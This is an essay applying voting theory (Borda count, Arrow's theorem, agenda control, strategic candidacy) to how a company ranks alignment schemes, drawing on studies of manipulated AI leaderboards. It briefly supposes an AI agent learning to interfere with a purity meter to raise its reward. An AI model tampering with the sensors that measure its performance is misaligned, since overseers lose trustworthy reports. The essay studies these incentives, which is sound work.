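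A developer who says that a ranking method satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives could therefore mean either condition. Only menu independence protects a comparison from someone who adds or removes schemes, and it is hard to achieve. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more schemes, a rule that turns every possible profile of rankings into a complete order and respects unanimous preferences either has a dictator or violates both conditions.

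### A decoy

Suppose the company is comparing only Schemes A and O, and A's proponent adds Scheme E. E is the same as A, except that the agent also writes an explanation of each plan, and the engineer's approval depends partly on the explanation's length. E looks like a serious proposal because Farquhar and colleagues mention letting an agent explain its action to the overseer. The company adds explanation length to its list as a minor unwanted variable. E then has the same serious incentives as A in every diagram, plus one minor incentive that A lacks, so it ranks just below A in all five diagrams.

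| Diagrams | Ranking | A's points | O's points | E's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, G2, G3 | O, A, E | 1 in each | 2 in each | 0 |
| G4, G5 | A, E, O | 2 in each | 0 | 1 in each |
| Borda total | | 7 | 6 | 2 |

A wins the Borda count, although every diagram still ranks A and O in the same order as before. E is a decoy, a scheme that has no prospect of winning but changes the result. It sits between A and O in G4 and G5, which doubles A's lead in each from one point to two. In the other three diagrams E is below both schemes, so O's lead stays at one point. Under pairwise majority O still beats A three to two, and it beats E by the same margin.

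In general, suppose *p* diagrams rank A above O and *q* rank O above A. With *k* decoys of this kind, A's Borda lead over O is

p(k + 1) − q.

A single decoy is enough if *q* is less than twice *p*. In the previous section, a proponent who trailed by 60 diagrams to 40 had to add 21 more to reverse a majority vote. Under the Borda count, one decoy overcomes the same deficit. A deficit of 80 to 20 takes four decoys, and if no diagram ranks A above O, no number of decoys is enough.

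O's proponent can respond by adding a decoy ranked just below O in every diagram. O then leads A by 11 points to 9. If both sides keep adding decoys, A's side needs about three for every two of O's, so the side that can invent variants faster or persist longer has the advantage.

Blin reports that Condorcet told Borda that voters could easily manipulate Borda's method. Borda replied, "My system is only for honest men". Requiring honest voters would not have helped in the example, because all five diagrams already count as honest voters.

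Some scholars defend the Borda count's sensitivity to other options. In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, Maskin (2024) argues that Arrow's condition is unjustifiably strong. The political scientist Gerry Mackie makes a related point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the 2000 American presidential election. Preferences about Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. But Arrow's condition also excludes preferences about Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and so was a relevant alternative in the ordinary sense.

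One reason to use that extra information is that it may show how strongly a voter feels. A voter who ranks several candidates between Gore and Bush probably sees a bigger difference between the two than a voter who ranks them side by side. This argument is much weaker for causal diagrams. Under G4, A has no serious incentives and O has one, whether or not the comparison includes E. The analyst can read the size of the gap from these counts and has no reason to infer it from the number of schemes compared.

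### Splitting a rival's first places

Under plurality, a decoy ranked below A does not help A, because it never comes first. A's proponent would do better to enter several versions of O, which can split O's first-place rankings.

Suppose the company can buy its purity meter from three manufacturers, and A's proponent proposes listing O as three schemes, one for each manufacturer. The three versions have the same serious incentives, but small differences in minor unwanted variables put the first version on top under G1, the second under G2 and the third under G3. A still comes first under G4 and G5, so it wins with two first places to one for each version of O, even though every version of O ranks above A under three of the five diagrams.

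The versions need not differ. If two identical copies of O tie for first under G1, G2 and G3, and the company splits each first place equally between them, each copy gets one and a half first places, and A wins with two.

A slightly inferior copy of a scheme helps the original under the Borda count, but under plurality a copy takes first places from it. Votes can split this way even when nobody is manipulating the comparison, for instance if three manufacturers each enter their own version of O. A company that wants to list every variant for completeness should first find out how its combining rule treats duplicates. Some rules ignore them, though that is a narrower guarantee than menu independence.

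### Regret over schemes the company did not choose

Minimax regret is a rule from decision theory for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Here, a scheme's regret under a diagram is its number of serious incentives minus the lowest number that any scheme on the menu has under that diagram. The company picks the scheme whose largest regret across the diagrams is smallest.

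| Diagram | Regret with A and O on the menu | Regret with A, O and F on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | A 1, O 0 | A 1, O 0, F 2 |
| G2 | A 1, O 0 | A 1, O 0, F 2 |
| G3 | A 1, O 0 | A 2, O 1, F 0 |
| G4 | A 0, O 1 | A 0, O 1, F 0 |
| G5 | A 0, O 2 | A 0, O 2, F 0 |
| Largest | **A 1, O 2** | **A 2, O 2, F 2** |

A wins against O alone, but adding F produces a three-way tie. The change comes entirely from G3, where F has no serious incentives. Under G3, choosing A leaves the company with one more serious incentive than choosing O, but two more than choosing F. A's proponent therefore has a reason to leave F out of the comparison, even though A easily beats F by majority. If the device were a single node in G5, A and O would tie without F, each with a largest regret of 1, and adding F would make O the sole winner.

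Adding a very safe but useless option has a stronger effect. Suppose someone adds "do not use an agent", which has no serious incentives under any diagram. Every scheme's regret then equals its own count, so the rule becomes the worst-case rule. A, O and F tie at 2, and the new option wins with 0 because the path test doesn't measure whether the water gets treated. If the company then dismisses that option as impractical without recalculating, A has lost its lead because of an option the company never meant to adopt.

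This sensitivity is not necessarily a mistake. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. If the company aims to avoid missing a much better scheme, F's arrival is a good reason to reconsider A. If it aims to have few unwanted incentives, F's arrival has no bearing on how A and O compare. Either way, a scheme should create regret only if the company could have installed it.

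The table below shows how A and O rank under each rule when only the menu changes. In the last column, O stands for whichever of its three versions does best.

| Rule | A and O only | Add the decoy E | Add F | Enter O as three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | O ahead | O ahead | O ahead | O ahead |
| Borda count | O ahead | **A ahead** | **A ahead** | O ahead |
| Plurality | O ahead | O ahead | **tie** | **A ahead** |
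| Minimax regret | A ahead | A ahead | **tie** | A ahead |
| Total count | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| Worst case | tie | tie | tie | tie |

Pairwise majority always ranks A and O in the same order, but adding F leaves no overall winner, because F beats O and loses to A.

### Losing schemes that decide the winner

F comes last under the Borda count, but including it makes A win instead of O. Suppose the firm that makes F also sells purity meters. It knows F will lose and would rather the company chose O and bought a meter, so it should withdraw F.

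Economists call this strategic candidacy. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) show in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* that under every voting procedure that respects unanimity and has no dictator, there is at least one situation in which a candidate who does not win can change the result by entering or leaving. In *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, Eraslan and McLennan extend the analysis to procedures that may name several winners and to voters who rank some candidates equally. They call a procedure candidate stable if no candidate can manipulate it by withdrawing.

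The company's five diagrams show why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule always names one winner and settles any contest between two schemes by majority. O beats A, A beats F and F beats O. The rule has to choose one of them when all three are on the menu:

- If it chooses A, withdrawing F makes O the winner.
- If it chooses O, withdrawing A makes F the winner.
- If it chooses F, withdrawing O makes A the winner.

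Whichever scheme the rule picks from the full menu, removing some losing scheme can change the result. This can happen even if every diagram is true, so strategic candidacy is a separate problem from the false rankings in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Like that theorem, the result of Dutta and colleagues does not show how common the problem is. But it may well be worse for alignment schemes than for politicians, because entering a scheme may take only a few pages of description, while standing for office takes money and time. One organisation can also enter several schemes and withdraw any that prove inconvenient.

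### Evidence from rankings of AI models

Researchers have measured menu effects in rankings of AI models, where there are many entries and the incentive to win is strong.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate language models with complete data and ranked them on accuracy, running time and length of output. They then averaged each model's three ranks, which is equivalent to a Borda count with three voters. When they added one more model and recalculated, at least one pair of the original 15 changed places in 44 of the 57 subjects.

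In world history, for example, the added model was a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all 15 others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was. In the overall ranking, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, GPT-3.5 rose from fifth to fourth, and Llama-2 came last. Llama-2 happened to change the order of the other models in the way that E is designed to.

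Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a subject counts towards the 44 out of 57 if just one pair changes places. With only three voters, many average ranks are also close together. The experiment shows that reversals are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how likely a new entry is to reverse one particular verdict, such as A against O.

Of the available evidence, this is the most similar to a comparison of alignment schemes. The three metrics play the same role as diagrams because they are few, they rank the same options, and they often conflict, since a more accurate model may also be slower. The reversals come from the arithmetic of ranks, which is the same whether the ranks come from metrics, people or diagrams. A company that adds up ranks across diagrams should expect the same kind of reversals, at least when its diagrams disagree as much as these metrics did.

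In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied rankings based on human votes. On LMArena, a website for comparing AI models, people read two anonymous answers and choose the better one. A statistical procedure called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two AI models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. Earlier work showed that the procedure implicitly optimises for the Borda count, so Fleisig and colleagues suspected it would have the Borda count's weaknesses.

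They tested this offline with a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. For each model, they simulated adding ten copies of whichever existing model would help it most, assuming that each copy would perform exactly like the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most were between one and seven. Models just below a cluster of close competitors tended to be easier to move, since a small increase in score takes them past several rivals.

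The researchers also looked for unplanned menu effects. They removed whole families of models, such as all the Claude models, and found that this could move a remaining model by one to four places relative to the others. Removing a family also removes many votes, so they compared the results with those from removing the same number of votes at random. Random removal explained some but not all of the movement.

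These effects should have the same direction in a Borda count across diagrams, but not the same size. The simulated gains assume a well-informed manipulator who chooses the best copy for each model. Copies on LMArena also add votes to the statistical fit, which has no equivalent when each diagram supplies one ranking. Ten versions of Scheme A would also be much easier to notice on a menu of three schemes than ten copies among dozens of models, though a proponent of A needs only one extra version.

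*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when a company gains by submitting copies of its own model. The paper assumes conditions favourable to the ranking system, in which all voters' choices follow the same Bradley–Terry model, so there would be a single correct ranking with unlimited votes. With limited votes, each copy gets a different random sample, and some copies do better than others by luck. A company that cares only about its highest-placed model therefore gains by submitting copies, which the paper compares to holding extra lottery tickets.

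A copy also changes the competition for everyone else, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect shrinks as votes accumulate, at a rate of at most one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. They show that an additional copy pays whenever a model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first, provided there are enough models and enough votes per pair. In their simplest example, *n* companies have equally good models, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them enters *k* copies, its chance rises to

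k / (k + n − 1).

With ten companies and five copies, that is 36% instead of 10%. In simulations based on the website as it was on 1 January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes per pair.

This mechanism does not carry over directly, because diagrams have no sampling noise. Two identical schemes have the same paths, so they get the same count when drawn correctly. But the people who draw the diagrams make mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an analyst overlooks a real path in 20% of drawings. A scheme entered once has a 20% chance of getting an undeserved low count. If its proponent enters three near-identical versions and the analyst draws each one separately, the chance that at least one benefits is 49%. Extra entries would also help if a panel of people or AI systems judged the schemes separately and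 often disagreed.

### Sponsored drug trials

In these studies of AI rankings, researchers changed which options were compared to test the effect. In one case from medicine, interested parties chose the comparisons and published the results. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs to see whether the drug a trial favoured depended on which company had paid for the trial. In 90% of the company-funded studies, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid.

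The cycle in the title comes from different sponsors running different trials, whereas the majority cycle in the water company's example comes from one fixed set of diagrams. The review identified possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports. Most of these are closer to drawing a rival badly than to leaving it out. A company can also choose which competitor to test against and whether to run a trial, and readers cannot separate the effect of those choices from bias inside the trial using the published results alone.

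The case is therefore weak evidence about the effect of choosing which rivals are compared, but good evidence that comparisons designed by an interested party tend to favour that party, even in a field with randomised trials and regulators, which the comparison of alignment schemes lacks. A later review, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, searched for blinded trials of all 36 pairings of nine drugs. That approach stops any one sponsor from choosing which drugs are compared, but it can only include pairings that someone has already tested.

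### When a new rival should change the verdict

A strict ban on menu effects would go too far, because a new option sometimes provides information about the old ones. Blin gives an example adapted from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have steak or spaghetti and chooses steak as the safer option. The diner then learns that lobster is also available, takes this as a sign that the kitchen is good, and sensibly switches to spaghetti.

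Something similar could happen at the water company. Suppose a supplier enters a scheme that rewards the average reading of two separate meters. Its documentation describes a pilot in which an agent learned to interfere with a single meter. This is evidence for e2, so the analysts who drew G1 and G2 add that link to their diagrams. A and O then each have one serious incentive under G1, so they tie there. O stays ahead under G2 and G3, and A under G4 and G5, so O's three-to-two win becomes a two-all draw.

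Neither independence condition forbids this, because the diagrams have changed. The company could now remove the two-meter scheme from the menu, and A and O would still be tied. Removing E, however, would make O the Borda winner again, because E provided no information about A or O. A proponent who defends a new entry as informative should be able to name the link in the diagrams that it helped to settle.

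A strong newcomer may also be entitled to change the result even if it brings no information about the others. *Split Cycle* (2020) argues that a voting method should not prevent every change that a new candidate causes. If a majority prefers the newcomer to the previous winner, the voters have a new complaint, and it may be fair for someone else to win. The paper proposes a narrower protection, under which a candidate who would win without the newcomers should remain a winner after they enter if a majority prefers that candidate to each of them.

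This test treats E and F differently. O beats A when only those two are compared, and it also beats E by three diagrams to two, so adding E should not make O lose. The Borda count fails this test. But F beats O by three diagrams to two, so the test allows O to lose when F is added. A proponent of O could still object if A won, since O beats A. That objection is about how the company resolves a majority cycle. If the company compares the schemes two at a time, the winner depends on which pair it compares first.

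## Choosing the order of comparison

A company that compares schemes two at a time can keep the winner of each pair and compare it with the next scheme. This sequential comparison saves work, since eleven schemes need ten comparisons instead of 55. It also happens unplanned when a company compares the scheme it already uses with each new proposal.

With all three schemes on the water company's menu, O beats A by three diagrams to two, A beats F by four to one, and F beats O by three to two. There are three possible orders:

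| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| O against A | O, 3–2 | O against F | F, 3–2 |
| O against F | F, 3–2 | F against A | A, 4–1 |
| A against F | A, 4–1 | A against O | O, 3–2 |

Whichever scheme enters last wins. Each scheme loses to only one rival, and the rival that would beat the last scheme has already lost to the third scheme in the first comparison.

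A's proponent therefore wants the company to compare O and F first, and could argue that it should pick the better automatic reward before comparing it with an engineer's approval. O's proponent could reply that the company should choose between A and F first, because both depend on how engineers rate plans. F's proponent could say that A and O should be compared first, because neither needs a trained predictor. All three suggestions sound like ordinary project planning.

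### When the order matters

A scheme that beats every other by majority wins in any order, because it wins every comparison it enters. For example, if the company never retrains the predictor on the agent's plans, F beats each rival by three diagrams to two, so the order makes no difference. If no two schemes tie, the order can change the verdict only when the majorities form a cycle and no scheme beats all the others.

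Such cycles are easy to find in rankings of AI models. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found majority cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Because the search covered many combinations of models and metrics, 51 in 57 is not the chance that a given comparison of three models will produce a cycle. A cycle among weak models also doesn't matter if one model beats them all.

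A proponent can find an order in which the favoured scheme wins without searching through the almost 20 million orders in which eleven schemes can meet. The proponent only needs a chain that starts with the favoured scheme and includes every other, with each scheme beating the next. If the company introduces the schemes from the bottom of the chain upwards, the favoured scheme enters last and wins.

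This can lead the company to adopt a scheme that ranks below the same alternative in every diagram. Suppose the menu contains A, O, F and the decoy E, which ranks just below A in every diagram. The company first compares A with O, and O wins. F then beats O. Finally, the company compares E with F, and E wins by two diagrams to one, with ties under G4 and G5. The company adopts E, although A ranks above it in all five diagrams.

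### Accepting or rejecting one scheme at a time

Parliaments call sequential comparison the amendment procedure. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland among the countries that use it. Many other European countries, including Germany and Denmark, use the successive procedure, which considers one option at a time and adopts the first that a majority prefers to all the options after it.

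Under the successive procedure, the water company would first decide whether to adopt one scheme, such as O, and would consider the others only if it rejected that one. A diagram supports adopting a scheme if it ranks that scheme above all those remaining. No scheme ranks first in more than two of the five diagrams, so the company always rejects the first scheme it considers and decides between the other two by majority. A wins if the company considers O first, F wins if it considers A first, and O wins if it considers F first. A's proponent can therefore get A adopted by persuading the company to consider O first.

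The successive procedure can also reject a scheme that beats every other. If the company never retrains the predictor, for example, F beats both rivals. But F ranks first under only one diagram, G3, so if the company considers F first, it rejects F and then chooses O over A. F would win if the company considered it second or last.

The amendment procedure is the better choice if the main worry is manipulation of the order. Yang notes earlier work showing that any option that can win under the amendment procedure in some order can also win under the successive procedure in some order. A study by Bredereck and colleagues also found the amendment procedure more resistant to agenda control. But if someone can add or remove options, Yang's results favor the successive procedure, because working out which options to add or remove is computationally easy under the amendment procedure and can be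 hard under the successive one. Working out which voters to add or remove can be hard under both procedures.

As with other voting rules, this hardness is no obstacle when comparing only three schemes. Yang also notes that, in several experiments, computers often solved theoretically hard election problems efficiently.

A third procedure, which Yang calls full amendment, compares each scheme with all the later ones and eliminates it unless it beats every one of them. For any given order, its winner either matches the winner under each of the other two procedures or beats it by majority. The order still matters, because in the water company's cycle the first scheme considered still loses.

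### Votes between groups of schemes

An agenda can also start with a choice between groups. The company might first ask whether the reward should come from a measured outcome (O) or from a judgement of the agent's plans (A or F), and settle the details later. A diagram is used to rank individual schemes, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing a group from that ranking. The analyst could choose the group that contains the top-ranked scheme, or avoid the group that contains the lowest-ranked one.

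| First vote | Verdict if diagrams follow their favourite | Verdict if diagrams avoid their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| O, or the pair A and F | A | O |
| A, or the pair O and F | F | A |
| F, or the pair A and O | O | F |

The result in the first row depends on G3, which ranks F first and A last. Under the first rule, G3 supports the pair, so the pair wins three to two and A then beats F. Under the second rule, G3 supports O, which wins immediately. A proponent who can choose both the question and the rule has two ways to get each of the three verdicts.

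The best-known evidence that such agendas work on real committees comes from a flying club that was choosing its aircraft. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how two members, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, had a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

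After writing about the club in 1977, Plott and Levine ran experiments on committees. They concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental, and that an agenda can influence a committee within a range of circumstances. They did not know the limits of that range, and they thought their principles for predicting the influence needed improvement.

People may use different rules for choosing between groups, and an agenda setter cannot see which rule each person uses. Plott and Levine's model therefore treated each person's rule as random. A proponent who works with diagrams does not have this problem, because the analyst applies one stated rule to every diagram.

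### McKelvey's theorem

An agenda setter with three fixed schemes can choose only among three verdicts. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that an agenda setter who can also invent proposals has far more power.

In McKelvey's model, each point in a space of two or more dimensions is a possible policy. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. McKelvey proved that **if every point loses to some other point by majority vote, then a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.** The condition almost always holds, because an unbeaten point exists only if the voters' ideal points line up in a very particular way. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to preferences that do not depend on distance, requiring only that each voter's preferences be continuous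 and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

Alignment schemes can be treated as points in a space when they differ in settings the company can adjust. Scheme A might have an oversight budget (how much of the engineer's time the company pays for) and a training horizon (how many future steps count towards the agent's reward). Each combination of these settings is then a point on a plane. The company could score each combination for safety and usefulness under several diagrams, and different diagrams could favour different combinations.

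Suppose three diagrams, H1, H2 and H3, have ideal combinations at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each two units from the centre. The company starts at the centre, and a proponent makes three proposals. The table gives the distance from each proposal to each ideal, and smaller is better.

| Proposal | H1 | H2 | H3 | Result against the previous proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | |
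| First | 3.90 | 1.95 | 1.95 | wins, with H2 and H3 |
| Second | 3.85 | 5.12 | 1.85 | wins, with H1 and H3 |
| Third | 3.75 | 5.05 | 6.95 | wins, with H1 and H2 |

Every proposal wins by two to one, yet the final result is worse than the start under all three diagrams. To construct each proposal, the proponent picks two diagrams and reflects the current point across the line through their ideals. The reflection is exactly as far from both ideals as the current point is, so a proposal just short of it is slightly better under those two diagrams, however bad it is under the third. Majority voting counts a gain of 0.05 the same as a loss of 5, so the proponent can repeat this with a different pair each time.

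Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out what the agenda setter needs. The setter must know everyone's preferences, and in each round voters must vote for the option they prefer, even if only slightly. The setter must also be free to propose any number of alternatives, as different from one another as necessary, and to have the current policy voted on first.

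They also show how limited the setter's power is when few votes are allowed. Call a line a median line if no more than half the ideal points lie on either side of it. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and its centre is roughly the middle of the voters. If the yolk has radius *r* and the current policy is at distance *d* from its centre, then *k* votes can lead to a result no further out than

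d + 2kr.

In the example, *r* is 1 and *d* is 0, so three votes could take the company at most 6 units from the centre. The proponent's third proposal is about 5 units from it. Moving inwards is much easier, because the setter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the current policy.

Limiting the size of each change makes extreme results even harder to reach. Feld and colleagues calculate that if the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal can differ from the current policy by more than 6 units, a vote can move a policy that is 10 units out less than 0.6 units further out. At 30 units out, a vote can move it at most 0.2 units further.

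Feld and colleagues expect that the yolk will usually be small compared with the spread of the voters' ideals, especially when there are many voters. A company with three or five diagrams has less reason to expect a small yolk. In the example, the yolk extends halfway from the centre to each ideal.

Another limit comes from the common parliamentary rule that the current policy enters the voting last, so any replacement must beat it directly. This protects the current scheme whether or not it is safe. If the water company already used O and followed this rule, A's proponent could not win by reordering the comparisons, because O beats A. F could still replace O if someone kept A out of the comparison.

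McKelvey's theorem doesn't apply to a comparison that uses only the path test. A slightly larger oversight budget usually doesn't change the paths or the number of unwanted incentives. Many neighbouring points would therefore tie, and the small gains in the table would disappear. The theorem becomes relevant once analysts add numbers to their diagrams and score the schemes on a continuous scale.

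It also doesn't matter when the list of schemes is short and nobody can change it, since the proponent cannot add the intermediate proposals that make up the chain. But if a company allows new variants during the comparison, the proponent can add them. Each variant may look like a reasonable adjustment to the last winner, as the first two proposals in the example might have looked under the diagrams that supported them.

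### Voters who look ahead

Legislators may refuse to take part in such a chain if they can see that a small gain now will lead to a bad result later. In 1984 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that if voters look ahead, an agenda setter who has to announce the whole agenda in advance cannot reach any policy that the current one covers. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and every policy that beats A also beats B.

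*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which the setter prefers in that order. The current policy is *z*. A majority prefers *y* to *z*, *x* to *y* and *w* to *x*, so if voters do not look ahead, the setter proposes *y*, *x* and *w* in turn and gets *w*. In a version with three voters, all three prefer *z* to *w*. If they look ahead and the agenda is fixed, the best policy the setter can get is *x*.

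With three schemes in a cycle, looking ahead is less help. Suppose the company compares O with F and then compares the winner with A. If O wins the first round, it will beat A. If F wins, it will lose to A. A foresighted supplier therefore treats the first round as a choice between O and A, and O wins. Going through the other two orders in the same way gives this result:

| Scheme that enters last | Verdict if voters follow their rankings | Verdict if voters look ahead |
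|---|---|---|
| A | A | O |
| F | F | A |
| O | O | F |

Each scheme can still win under some order. A's proponent only needs to know how the suppliers will vote. If the suppliers will look ahead, the proponent should ask for F, rather than A, to enter last.

Ali and colleagues found that looking ahead also offers voters little protection if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. In their four-policy example, such a setter gets *w* in three rounds. With three rounds left, voters know that accepting *y* will eventually lead to *w*, while rejecting it will lead to *x*. A majority prefers *w* to *x*, so *y* passes. Given enough rounds, the setter can always get their favourite policy if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard spatial model with three or more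 dimensions.

The result depends on a deadline. Earlier studies found that the setter has much less power when voters can reopen the decision indefinitely. At the water company, the main concern is therefore a chair who decides both which schemes to compare next after each result and when the comparison ends.

The setter's influence also depends on the form of the agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that the reassuring results about foresighted voters assume the amendment procedure, while agendas in Congress often take other forms. When those forms are allowed, the setter has more influence even over voters who look ahead. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) shows, though, that for a class of simple agendas with foresighted voters, removing an option that loses to every other cannot change the outcome. E loses to both A and O, so under such an agenda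 it could not affect a comparison between them. The result would not apply if F were added, because E beats F.

McKelvey assumes that voters simply follow their preferences in each round. This is doubtful for legislators, who may vote with later rounds in mind, but exactly true of causal diagrams. G3 ranks F above O whether or not A comes next, so the analyst records the same vote in either case.

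Only the people who supply the diagrams can use foresight, as G3's supplier did by leaving out e2 to stop A from winning.

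## Choosing the rule that combines the rankings

The water company can remove the influence of the order by ranking all the schemes at once, but then it has to choose a rule for doing so. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule based only on rankings has some defect, so the company has to decide which defect it is most willing to accept.

### Arrow's theorem

A combining rule would ideally meet five conditions:

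- It accepts any profile of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every diagram ranks one scheme above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two schemes depends only on how each diagram ranks those two. This is Arrow's independence condition.
- No diagram is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the combined ranking always copies.

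**With at least three schemes and two diagrams, no rule meets all five.** Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gives a short proof for rules that treat all schemes alike. (Arrow's version doesn't assume this, so it needs an extra step.)

If every diagram ranks O above A, the combined ranking must do the same. We number the diagrams and, starting with the first, move A above O in one diagram's ranking at a time. Once every diagram ranks A above O, the combined ranking must too, so there is some diagram, *d*, at which O first loses its lead in the combined ranking.

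Diagram *d* is a dictator. Suppose it ranks a scheme P above a scheme Q, and the other diagrams rank those two in any way. Place a third scheme, R, between P and Q in *d*, below both in every earlier diagram and above both in every later one. By independence, the placement of R does not affect the combined order of P and Q. The diagrams up to and including *d* rank P above R, and the rest rank R above P. This is the pattern at which O lost its lead over A, so P is at least level with R in the combined ranking. The diagrams before *d* rank Q above R, and the rest rank R above Q. This is the pattern just before O lost its lead, so R is above Q in the combined ranking. P is therefore above Q in the combined ranking, however the other diagrams rank the two.

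Each familiar rule gives up something different:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | a ranking without cycles |
| Borda count | Arrow's independence condition |
| Plurality | Arrow's independence condition, and unanimity between schemes that never come first |
| Unanimity | a complete ranking |
| Following one chosen diagram | the ban on dictators |
| Total count and worst case | the restriction to rankings, since they use numbers |

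### Whether diagrams are voters in Arrow's sense

Arrow meant his theorem for human voters, and philosophers of science disagree about whether it covers other kinds. Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) applies it to the choice between scientific theories by treating each criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity, as a voter that ranks the theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can reasonably combine these criteria in many ways, but if Arrow's conditions apply, no way of combining them is acceptable.

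Okasha thought all the conditions were reasonable for theories. A strict empiricist might challenge the ban on dictators by letting fit with the data decide everything and using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha replied that data contain errors, and a theory that fits the data perfectly fits the errors too. With diagrams, the reason for the ban is that the company is not certain which of its five diagrams is right. If it were certain of G1, it should follow G1 alone, since ignoring the other four would wrong nobody.

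Morreau objected that criteria cannot produce every ranking. A theory's simplicity does not depend on the evidence, so any set of theories has only one correct ranking by simplicity. In his model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, Arrow's first condition would require a rule to handle more than two billion profiles, but the model can produce at most 511.

Diagrams are even more rigid than criteria. Given the company's list of unwanted variables, G1 can only rank the schemes O, A, F, because changing a link would make it a different diagram. If a neutral analyst has drawn the five diagrams and nobody will redraw them, only one profile is possible, so a condition about how the rule treats other profiles matters little.

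Morreau's objection is much weaker if the voters are suppliers who can each submit any diagram, and so any of the six strict rankings. It is also weaker if the company chooses its rule before anyone has drawn the diagrams. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow considered many profiles because people look for a procedure before they know what the preferences are. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) also answers Morreau on practical grounds, arguing that scientists should be able to use one rule for many sets of theories and criteria.

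Morreau proved a second theorem that limits the force of his own objection. It drops Arrow's first condition and requires only that every possible pattern of rankings of three schemes occur somewhere, perhaps with different schemes each time. If the rule treats all schemes alike, the proof above still works. Five diagrams can rank three schemes strictly in 7,776 patterns, so a single fixed profile would need at least 21 schemes to contain them all. The water company is comparing far fewer, but an organisation that reuses one rule for many comparisons might approach that number.

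In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepts that some criteria are rigid but points out that an impossibility result can still hold when fewer profiles are possible. He reports a partial result by the economist John Weymark for two criteria that both rank strictly, one fixed and the other free to vary. An acceptable rule exists in this case, but in any set of three theories, a single criterion alone decides the ranking of at least one pair.

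Suppose, for example, that a settled diagram ranks scheme A first, O second and F last, while a disputed one might rank them in any order. The company could always put F last and let the disputed diagram choose between A and O. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions for every combination of rankings that can arise. But the settled diagram then has no influence on the only choice left, between A and O.

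### Using more information than rankings

Okasha's preferred way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that rules meeting the other conditions exist if voters supply numbers that are comparable between voters. Numbers that are not comparable generally do not help. One of Okasha's examples of a number a voter could supply is the count of adjustable parameters in a statistical model, which measures the model's simplicity. Counts of serious incentives look similar, and a company that adds them up across diagrams is using Sen's way out.

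Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubted that comparable numbers are available in most of science. Even fit with the data, which looks precise, depends on a convention, because a statistician could sum the squares of the errors or their fourth powers. The objection is at least as strong for diagrams, because splitting G5's device into two nodes doubles O's count under that diagram.

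Okasha replied that criteria don't need a shared unit if each has its own scale with a true zero and no negative values. Percentage changes are then comparable, which is enough to avoid the impossibility. A company could apply this by multiplying each scheme's counts across the diagrams instead of adding them. Doubling every count under G5 would then double every product and leave the ranking unchanged. But in the example, each scheme has no serious incentives under at least one diagram, so all three products are zero.

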